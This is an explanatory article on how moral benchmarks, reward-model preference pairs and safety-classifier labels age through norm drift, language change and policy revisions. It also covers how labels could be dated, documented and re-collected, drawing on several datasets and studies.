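# Timestamping, versioning and refreshing moral benchmarks and reward-model data

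## What a moral label records and how it goes out of date

Developers of large language models have no formula for whether people will find an answer morally acceptable, so they ask people. Someone reads a sentence, a scenario or two chatbot answers and gives a verdict, such as "wrong", "hateful" or "the first answer is better". Researchers call what is judged an item and the recorded verdict a label. Developers use labels to build moral benchmarks that test a model, reward models that steer its training, and safety classifiers that screen text. Every label was given by particular people at a particular time, whether or not anyone recorded the date, and opinions, language and rules keep changing afterwards.

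### Moral benchmarks

A benchmark is a set of test items with an answer key and a scoring rule. In a moral benchmark, the answer key consists of human judgments of right and wrong, and a model's score is the share of items on which its answer matches the label. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) describes one such benchmark, ETHICS, which has more than 130,000 examples. Paid online workers wrote short scenarios, often in versions that differ by only a few words. Other workers relabelled each scenario, and the team discarded those with low agreement. Longer stories came from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. The team kept only stories with at least 100 votes and at least 95% agreement. They also avoided divisive subjects such as mercy killing, and they collected their data from English speakers in the United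 States, Canada and Great Britain.

That filter should make a benchmark of this kind resist slow drift better than one full of close calls. If 95% of voters agreed on a story, 45% of all voters would have to change their minds before the vote was tied. But the filter measures agreement in one population at one moment, so it doesn't show that the agreement is stable.

A label also leaves out the reason for the verdict. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had three people judge each of 500 items from ETHICS afresh. They treat the majority verdict as a practical reference point and explicitly not as moral truth. In one item, a driver refuses to pay at a toll booth because he stole the car. All three annotators rejected the excuse, and two of them marked it as irrelevant to the duty to pay. Every language model in the study also rejected it, but marked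 it as morally wrong. The label is the same in both cases, so people could change their reasons for a judgment over many years without changing the label, and asking them for new labels alone wouldn't reveal it.

### Preference pairs and reward models

Training instead uses preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to one prompt and a record of which answer a person preferred. Lambert describes how these are collected in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback (the family of methods that trains chatbots on such judgments). A labeller holds a conversation with a model, gets two candidate answers and marks a preference, sometimes on an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers then reduce the mark to a record of which answer was chosen and which was rejected. The chosen answer may still be bad, since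 the labeller only compared it with the other one. AI systems now make some of these choices, and Lambert says that the mix of human and AI preferences in the latest models is unknown. An AI judge trained on older human labels would presumably reflect the views of the time when those labels were made.

A reward model is a model that developers train on many preference pairs so that it gives any answer a numerical score. Those scores then steer the training of the language model itself. To get from choices to scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. For a prompt $x$ and two answers $A$ and $B$ it sets

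$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where the left side is the probability that a person prefers $A$ to $B$, $r$ is the reward of an answer, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. If $A$ leads by 1, the probability is about 73%, and if it leads by 3, about 95%. Training adjusts $r$ until the recorded choices are as probable as possible, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes as logistic regression on reward differences. Only the differences matter. Add 10 to every reward and all the probabilities stay put, so a score has no absolute meaning.

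Nothing in the formula refers to time. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* spells out one of the assumptions behind its use: 

every answer to a prompt has a utility value that exists and is deterministic. That paper, published in 2024, ties the value to the prompt and the answer and to nothing else, so there is no place in it for a date. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, make the same point about time directly: the standard model assumes that preferences do not change, and they replace it with one whose rewards depend on the date of the judgment.

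Suppose 80 of 100 labellers preferred answer $A$ in 2019, and only 20 of 100 prefer it in 2026. The best-fitting reward difference is about +1.4 for the first batch, about −1.4 for the second, and zero for the two combined. A reward model trained on the combined data therefore scores the two answers as equally good, which was the majority view in neither year. The fitting procedure can't distinguish the change of opinion from careless labelling. Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* that preferences drift both during and after labelling, and calls their instability a problem for the practice of collecting a label once and training on it repeatedly.

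### Safety classifiers

A safety classifier, such as Google's Perspective API or OpenAI's Moderation API, is a model that marks text as allowed or disallowed, or scores how harmful it is. Developers typically train such a model on texts that people have labelled. There are two kinds of label, which can look identical in the data file. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call labelling "descriptive" when annotators give their own opinion and "prescriptive" when they apply written guidelines, even if they disagree with them.

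A social media company needs prescriptive labels because its classifier has to enforce a content policy, the written rules that define which text counts as a violation. These rules can be long; guidelines for Facebook's moderators that a whistleblower shared in 2021 ran to 300 pages. Labels from annotators who follow detailed guidelines largely record those guidelines. When Röttger and colleagues gave the same 200 Twitter posts to different groups, annotators who gave their personal view of what was hateful agreed with one another about 74% of the time, while annotators with detailed guidelines agreed about 94% of the time.

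### Four ways to age

A dataset built from such labels can go out of date in four ways, and a fix for one may do nothing for another.

Norm drift happens when people come to judge an item differently even though the item hasn't changed. Some papers call this concept shift, although *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses that term to cover changes in language as well. The remedy is re-collection, which means asking people to judge the existing items again later. Adding new items doesn't fix the problem, since the old ones keep their old verdicts. Starting from fresh material helps only for a while. *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (2025), a collection of moral stories for training AI systems, includes only recent stories so that it matches recent norms, but it too will go out of date as norms change.

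Words and situations change too. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "gammon", a word for ham that became a political insult. A labeller who once rightly passed a sentence calling someone a gammon might flag it today, without having changed any opinion about insults, because the sentence now means something else. The right repair is to rewrite, replace or drop such items, and to add items for new words, since relabelling can't add a slur that is missing from the dataset. According to *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025), word lists for detecting hate speech miss new slurs and flag harmless text because language changes.

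These two kinds of ageing are hard to tell apart in practice. When a group reclaims a slur, the word's meaning and how people judge its use change together, and Di Bonaventura and colleagues don't try to separate such shifts in their data. Asking labellers what they take an item to mean, as well as how they judge it, would probably help.

A benchmark can be uninformative even when all its labels are current. A model may have been trained on the test items, since public test sets end up in the web text that developers collect (data leakage), or all the leading models may score near the top, so the results no longer separate them (saturation). *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) reports both problems for benchmarks of moral values. New labels fix neither, so testers need unseen or harder items, and at some point they need to retire the benchmark.

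Developers seem to notice leakage and saturation before they notice changes of meaning. Li and colleagues interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks, which test a model's tendency to behave unsafely. The interviewers tried to keep the conversation on changes of meaning, but the developers kept bringing up leakage and saturation as more pressing worries. Only one of the five regularly updated his benchmark, which is discouraging, though five people, mostly from the researchers' own network, can't represent the whole field.

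Finally, the owner of a content policy can rewrite it even when public opinion has not changed. If a platform decides that a category of joke now counts as harassment, its old labels for those jokes are wrong as soon as the new rule takes effect. Trained annotators then need to label the affected texts again under the new rules, because a new survey of what people find offensive would measure public opinion and not what the policy prohibits. Relabeling can in principle take little work, since only the items that fall under a changed rule need attention. But somebody has to know which items those are, and *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators usually do not record which guideline they relied on for each text. Without that record, the safe course is to review every item.

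### What 60 reversed judgments do to a score

Norm drift is the hardest of the four to spot from a list of results, because an out-of-date answer key still produces ordinary-looking scores. In a hypothetical benchmark of 1,000 items, the majority judgment has reversed on 60 since publication, and nobody has updated the key. A model that matches today's judgments on every item is marked wrong on those 60 and scores 94%, while a model that reproduces the old labels scores 100%.

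The problem is worse with a third model, which gives the old verdict on all 60 reversed items and makes 30 plain mistakes on the other 940.

| Model | Score against the old labels | Score against today's judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Matches today's judgments throughout | 94% | 100% |
| Reproduces the old labels throughout | 100% | 94% |
| Old verdict on the 60, plus 30 mistakes elsewhere | 97% | 91% |

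The third model beats the first by three points on the old key but loses by nine when both are scored against current judgments. Only 940 items have judgments that still hold, so a model that scores above 94% on the old key must have given some outdated verdicts, and one that scores 97% must have given at least 30. A developer who trains a model to raise its score beyond 94% is therefore training it towards the old norms.

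Six points matter because leading models often score closer together than that. In the comparison by Machidon and colleagues, three commercial models agreed with the human majority on 88.3% to 88.9% of items. On 500 items, that is a difference of about three, so a handful of reversed judgments could reorder such a ranking.

A score of 94% also doesn't show what caused the disagreement. Hendrycks and colleagues found that annotators in India matched 93.9% of the labels in the commonsense part of ETHICS, almost the same figure as in the hypothetical case. The disagreement there came from a difference in place rather than time, probably with some ordinary error mixed in.

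Factual benchmarks have already gone out of date in the same way, and there it is easier to prove. SelfAware, a set of test questions from 2023, gives China as the world's most populous country, so a model that correctly answers "India" is marked wrong. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) checked five popular factual benchmarks against web searches in July 2025 and found that between 24% and 64% of the time-sensitive questions had outdated answers. These percentages are approximate because the automated search was right only about nine times in ten. Moral labels can't be checked by searching, because no reference work lists the current majority verdict on, for example, whether a driver may ignore a toll. The only way to get it is to ask people again, and if only three people judge each item, some majorities will flip by chance even when norms haven't changed.

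## Dating labels and test items

A label and the text it belongs to each have a date, and the two can be years apart. Anyone comparing an old label with a new one needs both dates. They also need to know which question the annotator answered, under which instructions, and something about who the annotator was, because a change in any of these can look like a change of opinion.

### What a useful timestamp holds

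*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020), a large dataset of everyday norms, has examples of all these complications. Crowd workers read 104,000 one-sentence situations and wrote rules of thumb for them, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". Workers then answered a series of questions about the resulting 292,000 rules. The situations came from the archives of the advice column Dear Abby, a 2016 collection of everyday stories and two Reddit forums, so some of the text may have been years old when a worker read it. That matters for words like "gammon", whose meaning has changed.

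The questions call for different kinds of answers. One asks workers to guess what portion of people probably agree with the rule. Another asks how legal the action is "where you live", and the right answer can change abruptly when a legislature changes the law. For the moral verdict, workers had to record the judgment already contained in the rule, even if they disagreed with it. If a rule calls something rude, a worker who follows those instructions in 2040 will still mark it as bad, even if nobody minds it any more. Collecting the verdicts again would therefore not reveal norm drift, which could show up only in the answers about agreement.

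Forbes and colleagues also kept adding clarifications and examples to the instructions during the work. Partway through, they added "probably not" as an answer to the question of whether a character in the situation was really performing the action. Some of the Reddit items were labeled before that option existed, so they have "hypothetical" instead. In the data file, "hypothetical" therefore covers two different answers, and a user could tell which one the worker meant only if each label had a date or a guideline version.

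Of the 137 workers who took part, 89% identified as white and 94% had spent ten or more years in the United States. Fifty workers each judged a subset of 400 rules, and among them, women and people in cities tended to give higher estimates of how many others agree. If a second round of labelling recruited more women, the average estimate would probably rise a little even if nobody had changed their mind.

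A label record that keeps these things apart might look like this, with invented entries:

| Field | Example entry | Alternative explanation it helps to check |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the text | March 2016 | A word has changed its meaning |
| Date of the judgment | 14 April 2020 | The label is older than the release suggests |
| Question and answer options | Share of people who agree, five options | The question has changed |
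| Version of the instructions | Version 3 | The rules for annotators have changed |
| Annotator | Code number, age band, country | Different people answered |

Most of this is easy to keep. Crowdwork platforms usually log the time of each submission, so a team mainly has to save it. Information about annotators is harder to keep, since a code number, an age band and a country may together identify someone, and a team may have promised to delete such data after a fixed period. But researchers need the code number to ask the same person the same question again and estimate the retest flip rate, which is how often people change their answer to an item after a short gap.

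### Why a publication date is not enough

The Social Chemistry paper (Forbes and colleagues, 2020) gives no dates for the annotation. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reports that it ran from November 2019 to May 2020. The publication year is a decent guide in this case, but even the six-month range may be too coarse, because it includes the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. One of the social norms the Social Chemistry paper gives as an example is that it's good to shake hands with your opponent after losing. Workers in November 2019 and April 2020 might well have given different estimates of how many people agree with that, but users of the dataset can't check without a date on each label.

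In August 2024, Galarnyk and colleagues asked 11 language models the agreement question for the 400 rules that have 50 human answers each. The human answers were then 51 to 57 months old. The team counted the steps between each model's answer and the most common human answer on a five-step scale from "almost no one" to "universally true". A one-step difference could mean that the model misjudged the norm or that people's answers had changed since 2020. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and the team lists the time gap among its limitations.

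Any effect of the gap would also be hard to detect because the prompt has such a large effect. On rules from one Reddit forum, GPT-3.5 Turbo was 1.73 steps away on average when the prompt contained only the question and its options, and 0.61 steps away when a table described what the options meant. The models also have no single date. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o answered in the same month, but Di Bonaventura and colleagues give their training data cutoffs as September 2021 and October 2023 respectively, and much of that data is presumably older.

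The models' answers came closest to those of annotators under 40, which Galarnyk and colleagues interpret as a problem of whose views the models represent. Changing opinions could explain part of the match, if by 2024 the general public had moved towards what younger people thought in 2020. This is a guess that can't be tested without human answers from 2024.

### What datasheets ask about time

Dataset creators have a standard place to record dates. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, like those that manufacturers supply with electronic components. Creators answer a list of questions, including over what period they collected the data, whether the content dates from the same period (in a recent crawl of old news articles, it does not), and when they first published the dataset.

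A datasheet separates the age of the text from the date of collection, but it has no separate date for labelling. The labelling question only requires a description of the work, so a team that scraped posts in 2016, paid people to judge them in 2019 and published in 2020 could answer in good faith without recording the 2019 date. The answers also describe the dataset as a whole. Gebru and colleagues say that an updated dataset should have an updated datasheet, but that they don't intend datasheets for tracking versions.

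The *TAPS Responsibility Matrix* (2023), a tool for planning data-science projects, includes other questions about upkeep. Creators state whether there is an erratum, who will update the dataset and how often, whether older versions will remain available and, if not, how users will learn that a version is obsolete. The examples of updates are correcting labelling errors, adding items and deleting items. None of these covers a label that was right in 2019 but no longer holds, so a team could keep its dataset free of labelling errors for years without asking anyone to judge an item again.

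*Healthsheet* (2022), an adaptation for medical data, comes closer to what a moral benchmark needs. Its questions cover what changed between versions, whether the creators expect more versions, and whether a new version covers the same patients as the older ones. Applied to annotators instead of patients, the last question would help users tell whether labels changed because opinions changed or because different people did the labeling.

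The details are hardest to recover when outsiders write the documentation later. *MT-Adapted Datasheets for Datasets* (2020) provides a template for experts to document machine-translation datasets they may not have made. It expects that these experts will rarely know much about how the creators collected and processed the data. The template keeps the question about the first release date but drops the one about whether older versions will stay available, since an outside expert isn't responsible for that. Release dates are easy to look up, so they tend to remain available when labelling dates are lost.

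Hate-speech benchmarks often lack even dates for the text. Di Bonaventura and colleagues mark four of the six datasets they used (HateXplain, Implicit Hate Corpus, HateCheck and Dynabench) as having no timestamps. The other two have dates, but in one they show when people wrote the posts, and in the other when new words emerged. Neither dataset shows when annotators labelled the text. Preference pairs can also lose their dates if developers keep only the chosen and rejected answers, and a reward model that takes account of time, like the one by Son and colleagues, then lacks the dates it needs.

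### A time window for each label

If labels had dates, they could also expire. *Data Quality Dimensions for Fair AI* (Quaresmini and Primiero, 2023) proposes giving labels a time window and estimating the probability that a label becomes wrong within it. Users may treat the label as valid during the window, but after it ends, someone has to recheck both the labels and the set of answer options.

Their starting point is Cleanlab, a program that searches datasets for labelling errors on the assumption that each item has one correct label. They let the correct label change, and write the probability of a change as

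$$p_{\mathcal{T}}\big[(\tilde{y}=i)_{t_n} \mid (y^{*}=i)_{t_{n-m}}\big]$$

which is the probability, over a period $\mathcal{T}$, that label $i$ is wrong at time $t_n$, given that the same label was right $m$ steps earlier. They then set two conditions that a classifier must meet to count as fair over time. The change rate $\varepsilon$, which is the rise in the error rate between two dates, must stay below a limit $\pi$ that the user chooses. And the answer options must include a correct one for every item throughout the period. Social Chemistry broke that second rule in a small way when workers had no "probably not" to choose.

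Quaresmini and Primiero developed this formula for software that labels faces as male or female, a practice they oppose. In that setting, the correct label may change because the person in the picture has changed. But the formula depends only on whether a label is correct at two points in time, so it also applies to norm drift.

The arithmetic in their example is less useful. In a toy dataset of ten faces, the share of men whom the system labels as women rises from 0.2 to 0.6, so $\varepsilon = 0.4$. From this they calculate a 0.288 probability that a once-correct label is now wrong. But putting the printed values into their formula gives 0.96, or zero with the minus sign that the formula also allows. The formula also adds a change in an error rate to a share of the whole dataset, which are different quantities.

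A bigger obstacle is that calculating $\varepsilon$ requires the correct labels at both dates. For moral judgments, that means asking people again, but the team needs the window to decide when to ask. It would therefore have to re-collect labels at least once before it could set a window from data.

A simpler calculation shows what a measured rate would be good for. Assume that the majority judgment reverses on a fixed share $c$ of items each year and never reverses back. A label that is $t$ years old then still holds with probability $(1-c)^t$. A typical Social Chemistry label was about four and a half years old in August 2024, which gives these figures for the 400 rules:

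| Assumed yearly change rate | Labels out of date after 4.5 years | Years until 5% are out of date |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.2% (9 of 400) | 10.2 |
| 1% | 4.4% (18 of 400) | 5.1 |
| 2% | 8.7% (35 of 400) | 2.5 |
| 5% | 20.6% (82 of 400) | 1.0 |

A team that tolerates 5% outdated labels could wait ten years before refreshing them at the lowest rate of change, but only one year at the highest. The same calculation could set an expiry date for a whole benchmark. The results change little if judgments can reverse in both directions, with the 20.6% in the bottom row falling to 18.9%. Dating each label matters more, because a benchmark with a single publication date would treat old and new labels alike. At 2% a year, a one-year-old label has a 98% chance of still holding, and a ten-year-old label has an 82% chance.

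The rates in the table are made up, and for most moral datasets nobody has measured the real ones. A single rate for all items would probably be wrong anyway. Forbes and colleagues use "It's okay to have an abortion" as an example of a belief that about half of people share, and "It's bad to deliberately hurt your pets" as one that nearly everyone does. A shift of a few percentage points could reverse the majority on abortion, but even a much larger shift would not reverse the majority on pets. It would make sense to estimate separate rates for close calls and near-unanimous items, and to recheck the close calls first. Even then, a constant yearly rate would miss sudden changes, such as when a court ruling or a scandal changes many judgments within weeks.

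### What Hatevolution measured

In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura and colleagues used dated texts to test whether the models that do best on ordinary hate-speech benchmarks also do best as language changes. They tested 20 models: 11 open models from the FLAN-Alpaca, FLAN-T5 and mT0 families, four versions of RoBERTa trained on successive rounds of Dynabench, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, a small DeepSeek model, and the Perspective and Moderation APIs. Dynabench is a collection of examples that people wrote in rounds to fool the current model. The instruction was to classify a text as "respectful" or "toxic".

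**Dated posts.** One experiment used 3,000 English-language Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. They come from a dataset that Haber, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) describe in *Improving the Detection of Multilingual Online Attacks with Rich Social Media Data* and that focuses on Singapore. For each year, the team calculated an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of hateful posts that a model catches with the share of its alarms that are right. They did the same for harmless posts, averaged the two, and then averaged over the years:

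$$\text{time-sensitive F1} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} F1_t$$

GPT-4o scored highest, at 0.71. Its score on hateful posts fell from 0.76 in 2017 to 0.60 in 2022, and 15 of the 20 models were worse at recognising hateful posts in the final year than in the first. Most also got better at recognising harmless posts. Di Bonaventura and colleagues suspect that the models rely on older word associations and miss newer insults.

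Much of the six-year trend could instead come from a change in the share of hateful posts in the sample, and the published scores support this explanation. The smallest FLAN-T5 model correctly flagged no hateful posts in any year, yet its F1 on harmless posts rose from 0.67 in 2017 to 0.83 in 2022. If it labelled every post harmless, those scores imply that hateful posts fell from about 50% of the sample to about 29%. F1 depends on that share, even when a classifier's error rates on hateful and harmless posts stay the same. For example, a classifier that catches 75% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 25% of harmless ones has an F1 of 0.75 on both kinds when half the posts are hateful. When 29% are hateful, its F1 is 0.64 on hateful posts and 0.81 on harmless ones.

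**New words.** The other experiment used NeoBench, a set of sentence pairs in which a word from 2020 to 2023 replaces an older word without changing the meaning. Some of these words are coinages, such as "doomscrolling", and others are old words in a new sense, such as "ice" for petrol and diesel vehicles. Three members of the team labelled 341 pairs as hateful or not and took the majority vote. A model should give both sentences in a pair the same label. Six of the 20 models classified the two sentences differently in more than 10% of the pairs, and GPT-4o did so in 9.4%. Perspective API did so in only 2.9% and also classified the sentences best. Four models never did so, but three of them gave the same answer to every sentence and the fourth, DeepSeek, rarely gave a usable answer.

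It isn't clear that newness caused these changes. GPT-3.5 Turbo, with training data up to September 2021, changed its verdict on 12.4% of the pairs with words from 2020 and the same share of those with words from 2022. If unfamiliarity were the cause, the 2022 words should have changed more verdicts. Language models can be sensitive to small changes of wording even when the words are familiar. A comparison with pairs in which one familiar word replaces another would show how much of the effect is due to the new words.

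Di Bonaventura and colleagues mainly claim that static benchmarks, which don't change after publication, are a poor guide to performance on evolving language. Their evidence is Spearman's rank correlation, which is +1 when two tests rank the models identically, −1 when the orders are opposite and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlations they report are mostly negative, but all eight 90% confidence intervals include zero. On those figures alone, the safe reading would be that the study found no clear relationship.

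But the reported coefficients don't match the scores in the same paper. Ranking all 20 models by their printed scores and applying the usual formula gives clearly positive values:

| Static benchmark | Dated posts, reported | Dated posts, from printed scores | New words, reported | New words, from printed F1 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | −0.27 | +0.70 | −0.07 | +0.66 |
| Dynabench | −0.15 | +0.70 | −0.31 | +0.65 |
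| HateXplain | −0.25 | +0.75 | −0.19 | +0.68 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | −0.28 | +0.66 | +0.19 | +0.57 |

The difference is easy to see at the bottom of the rankings, where the four models with the lowest averages on the dated posts are all among the five lowest on HateCheck. For the new words, the team may have ranked the models by something other than F1, such as how often their predictions changed, but the dated posts have only one average per model to rank by. The team has published its code, so it should be possible to find the cause. Until someone does, the negative correlations are weak evidence that static benchmarks are misleading.

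The rankings disagree near the top. The RoBERTa models trained on the second, third and fourth rounds of Dynabench take the top three places on HateCheck and Dynabench, but come ninth to eleventh on the dated posts, behind the version trained on the first round alone. Extra rounds of examples written to fool a model didn't help here. Time may not be the reason, though. Each model's score is an average over years, so it would be the same if the posts from 2017 and 2022 swapped dates. A model may do worse on this test because it handles posts about Singapore badly in any year.

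The study also covers only English. The team notes that access to social media data has become a problem, which makes the test with dated posts hard to continue. The other test could keep drawing new words from dictionaries.

Neither experiment can detect norm drift. The test with new words keeps each sentence's meaning fixed and uses one set of verdicts, so it tests only vocabulary. The test with dated posts compares different posts from different years, so topics, word meanings and attitudes may all have changed between them. Only judgments of the same posts, repeated at different times, could show whether people have become stricter or more lenient.

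*HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026) lists 19 English words that gained a derogatory sense but kept their ordinary one, including "snowflake", "tart" and "curry". The team started from 21,263 entries in lists of abusive terms and narrowed them down using dictionary definitions, American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 and online posts from 2001 to 2024. They also had two language models judge the words in the role of an early 20th-century linguist and, separately, a modern one. Because repeated runs of the same model shared only about 20% of their selections, the team pooled ten runs per model, kept the words that both models had found and checked those by hand.

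A lexicon of this kind could flag benchmark items whose wording needs review. It can't be used to find the year a word became insulting, because the two archives leave a gap from 1964 to 2001. All 19 words changed from neutral to insulting. Franzese and colleagues attribute this to their sources, since old newspapers rarely printed open insults. The lexicon leaves out slurs that a community has reclaimed, although their labels may most need dates.

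## Collecting labels again

Re-collection, or asking people to judge old items again, measures norm drift only if nothing but the date differs between the two rounds. This is hard to arrange because the annotators, their instructions and their workload tend to change too, and people contradict their own earlier answers within days.

### Choosing the items

Few teams can afford to relabel a whole dataset, so they have to choose a sample. It should include a random set of anchor items, which stay the same in every later round and let the team estimate how much the labels have changed overall. It should also include items whose labels the team suspects are out of date, since those are the ones to repair first.

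Items whose labels may be out of date are fairly easy to find. They include close calls and items with words that have gained an insulting sense. *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* (2020) describes another way to find them, which is to infer from dated texts whether people treated a concept as a moral matter and whether they saw it as good or bad. The team used this method to find words whose moral standing changed between 1800 and 2000. Its output visibly matched human ratings, though only for a small number of topics. A benchmark team could run a similar search on recent text and collect new labels for the concepts that changed.

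An estimate based only on items with suspect labels would exaggerate how much labels change. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored some texts a second time. The more the annotators had disagreed about a text at first, the more its scores changed. But scores also changed for texts with almost no initial disagreement, mostly by up to 25 points. Rescoring only the disputed texts would not have shown this.

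The relabelling in *Digital Guardians* (2025) was a useful repair to a hate-speech test set, but it can't show how many labels had become outdated. The team ran GPT-4o three times over about 1,600 reader comments from German newspapers and found 314 labels that the model's majority verdict contradicted. Three annotators then relabelled those comments without seeing the old labels. They agreed with GPT-4o in about 64% of cases, and the share of hate speech in the test set rose from 20.7% to 25.2%. Nobody rechecked the other 80% of the labels, so any outdated label that GPT-4o agreed with is still there. The rise also can't be attributed to time, since the old labels may have been wrong from the start. Relabelling a random hundred of the undisputed comments would have given some idea of what the search missed.

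The 400 Social Chemistry rules with 50 human answers each already provide a set of anchor items for everyday norms. The rules come in equal numbers from four sources. The public files don't include the annotators' age, gender or income, but Galarnyk and colleagues got these details by writing to the dataset's creators. A team could therefore recruit a similar group of annotators today.

### Keeping the question and the annotators the same

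The new round has to use the old wording, answer options and instructions, including their flaws. Many teams that relabel old data want to improve it, so they change these things. In *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?*, Arhin, Baldini and colleagues (2021) relabelled 100 texts from each of three toxicity datasets themselves, using new guidelines. They gave each text three verdicts, including a strict one based on whether certain words appeared and another on whether the text would be acceptable from a member of the group it mentions. The new labels often differed from the old ones, but both the question and the annotators had changed. In *Harmful Language Datasets*, Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2023) also relabelled existing data under alternative definitions, and found that agreement between annotators remained very inconsistent. A team that wants better wording can ask the old question first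 and the new one afterwards, or give each version to half of the annotators.

A single new annotator can change the results a lot. In the final labelling round for *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator marked 66.7% of items as stigmatising, while two returning annotators marked 30.0% and 24.7%. If there had been one annotator per round and the rounds had been years apart, these figures could have been mistaken for a large change in attitudes.

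Bringing back the original annotators avoids that problem, but many won't return. In *Consistency is Key* (2023), only 16 of the 30 crowd workers who started a labelling task completed both rounds, which were two weeks apart. Those who do return may have learned from the work. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) measures how much a long annotation job changes people's labels by having them label the same texts before and after it. Returning annotators also can't represent people who have reached adulthood since the first round, and a population's opinion can change as younger people replace older ones, even if nobody changes their mind. The best plan is probably to use returning annotators to measure how individuals changed and a fresh group, recruited through the same channel with the same quotas, to measure how the population changed.

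### Asking the same person twice within days

Some annotators should also judge the same items twice within days or weeks. This gives a retest flip rate, which is needed to interpret the flips over a longer gap. Researchers seldom measure this rate. *Consistency is Key* searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found only 56 that reported how well annotators agree with themselves. Over a quarter of those gave too little information to work out the gap between the rounds, and most of the rest repeated the items within one session.

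In the team's own experiment, 16 people completed both rounds of labelling the same 50 texts as offensive or not offensive, two weeks apart. They gave the same answer 74.4% of the time, so the retest flip rate was 25.6%. The original annotators had disagreed strongly about these 50 texts, so the rate for an ordinary dataset is probably lower.

Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, had already found similar inconsistency in hate-speech labels over a comparable period. They worked in English and German because psychologists had reported that offensive phrases seem weaker in a second language. They expected people to be less consistent when the language changed between rounds, but did not find this effect. However, people agreed with their own earlier labels significantly less than dataset builders assume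 when they collect each label once.

A retest shouldn't come too soon, since annotators may remember what they answered. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated some pairs of chatbot answers again after a substantial delay, with the two answers in reverse order. Their ratings moved by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average on a five-point scale. Reversing the order is also useful for preference pairs, because an annotator who remembers only that they picked the left-hand answer, and picks left again, will contradict their earlier choice.

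Annotators may agree with one another in each round of labelling yet disagree with their own earlier answers. This pattern alone doesn't prove that norms have changed. *Consistency is Key* suggests that it might appear after a shift in values, such as the one that followed the #MeToo movement, but 14% of the offensive-language items already showed it after two weeks.

### Two weeks of kidney choices

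A much larger study of repeated moral choices is by Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*. Participants had to decide which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features:

- number of dependent children
- years of life the transplant would add
- alcoholic drinks per day before the diagnosis
- past violent crimes
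- obesity level
- hours per week the patient could work afterwards
- years on the waiting list
- chance of rejecting the organ

The team planned for each person to complete five sessions of 60 choices, with up to three days between sessions. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 132 completed all five. The team analysed the 404 who gave valid responses in at least three sessions.

Six scenarios came up twice in every session, so participants who completed the study judged each one ten times. The team shuffled the feature order and the patients' positions to make the scenarios hard to recognise. In two scenarios, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In two more, two features favoured each patient and the other four were equal. In the last two, four features favoured each patient.

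Depending on the scenario, participants departed from their own usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time on average, and they were steadiest on the lopsided choices. Retest flip rates instead compare one answer with another. Someone who departs from their usual answer with probability $d$ gives two different answers with probability $2d(1-d)$. If $d$ were the same for everyone, 6% would correspond to a flip rate of about 11%, and 20% to about 32%. The 25.6% for offensive language lies within that range.

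Keswani and colleagues argue that the instability isn't just random noise, because it was greater when participants found a choice hard, when they weighed more features, and when they took longer to answer. The link with difficulty is weak evidence for this, because people with fixed preferences and random noise in their answers would also be less consistent on hard choices. Under the Bradley-Terry model, someone whose utility for patient A is 3 higher than for patient B gives two different answers in about 9% of repeats, and this rises to 39% when the difference is 1.

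The team also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session and checked how often the models from two sessions made the same predictions. Agreement fell as the gap between the sessions grew, which random noise alone wouldn't explain, but the correlation was only −0.12. Some participants came to rely more on the feature that mattered most to them. This could come from reflection or fatigue, and the team can't tell which from the choices.

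These changes affected how well AI models could predict the choices. The team divided participants at the median on two measures: how steady their answers were, and how well their session models agreed. A small neural network that learned one person's preferences in Bradley-Terry form had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were unstable on both measures than for the 147 who were stable on both. For a version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's pooled choices, the difference was 5 points. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because if a person departs from their usual answer at random one time in five, even a perfect model of their preferences will be wrong 20% of the time. For the least stable group, models trained on one session also made more errors on sessions further from it in time, and the increase was statistically significant for three of the four training sessions.

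All this happened within about two weeks. Participants who completed five sessions took 201 hours on average, or a little over eight days. The study therefore measures short-term instability and can't show norm drift over years. Keswani and colleagues suggest that larger changes might appear over longer periods. For re-collection, the study is mainly useful as a warning about how many answers change within days.

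### Separating change from noise

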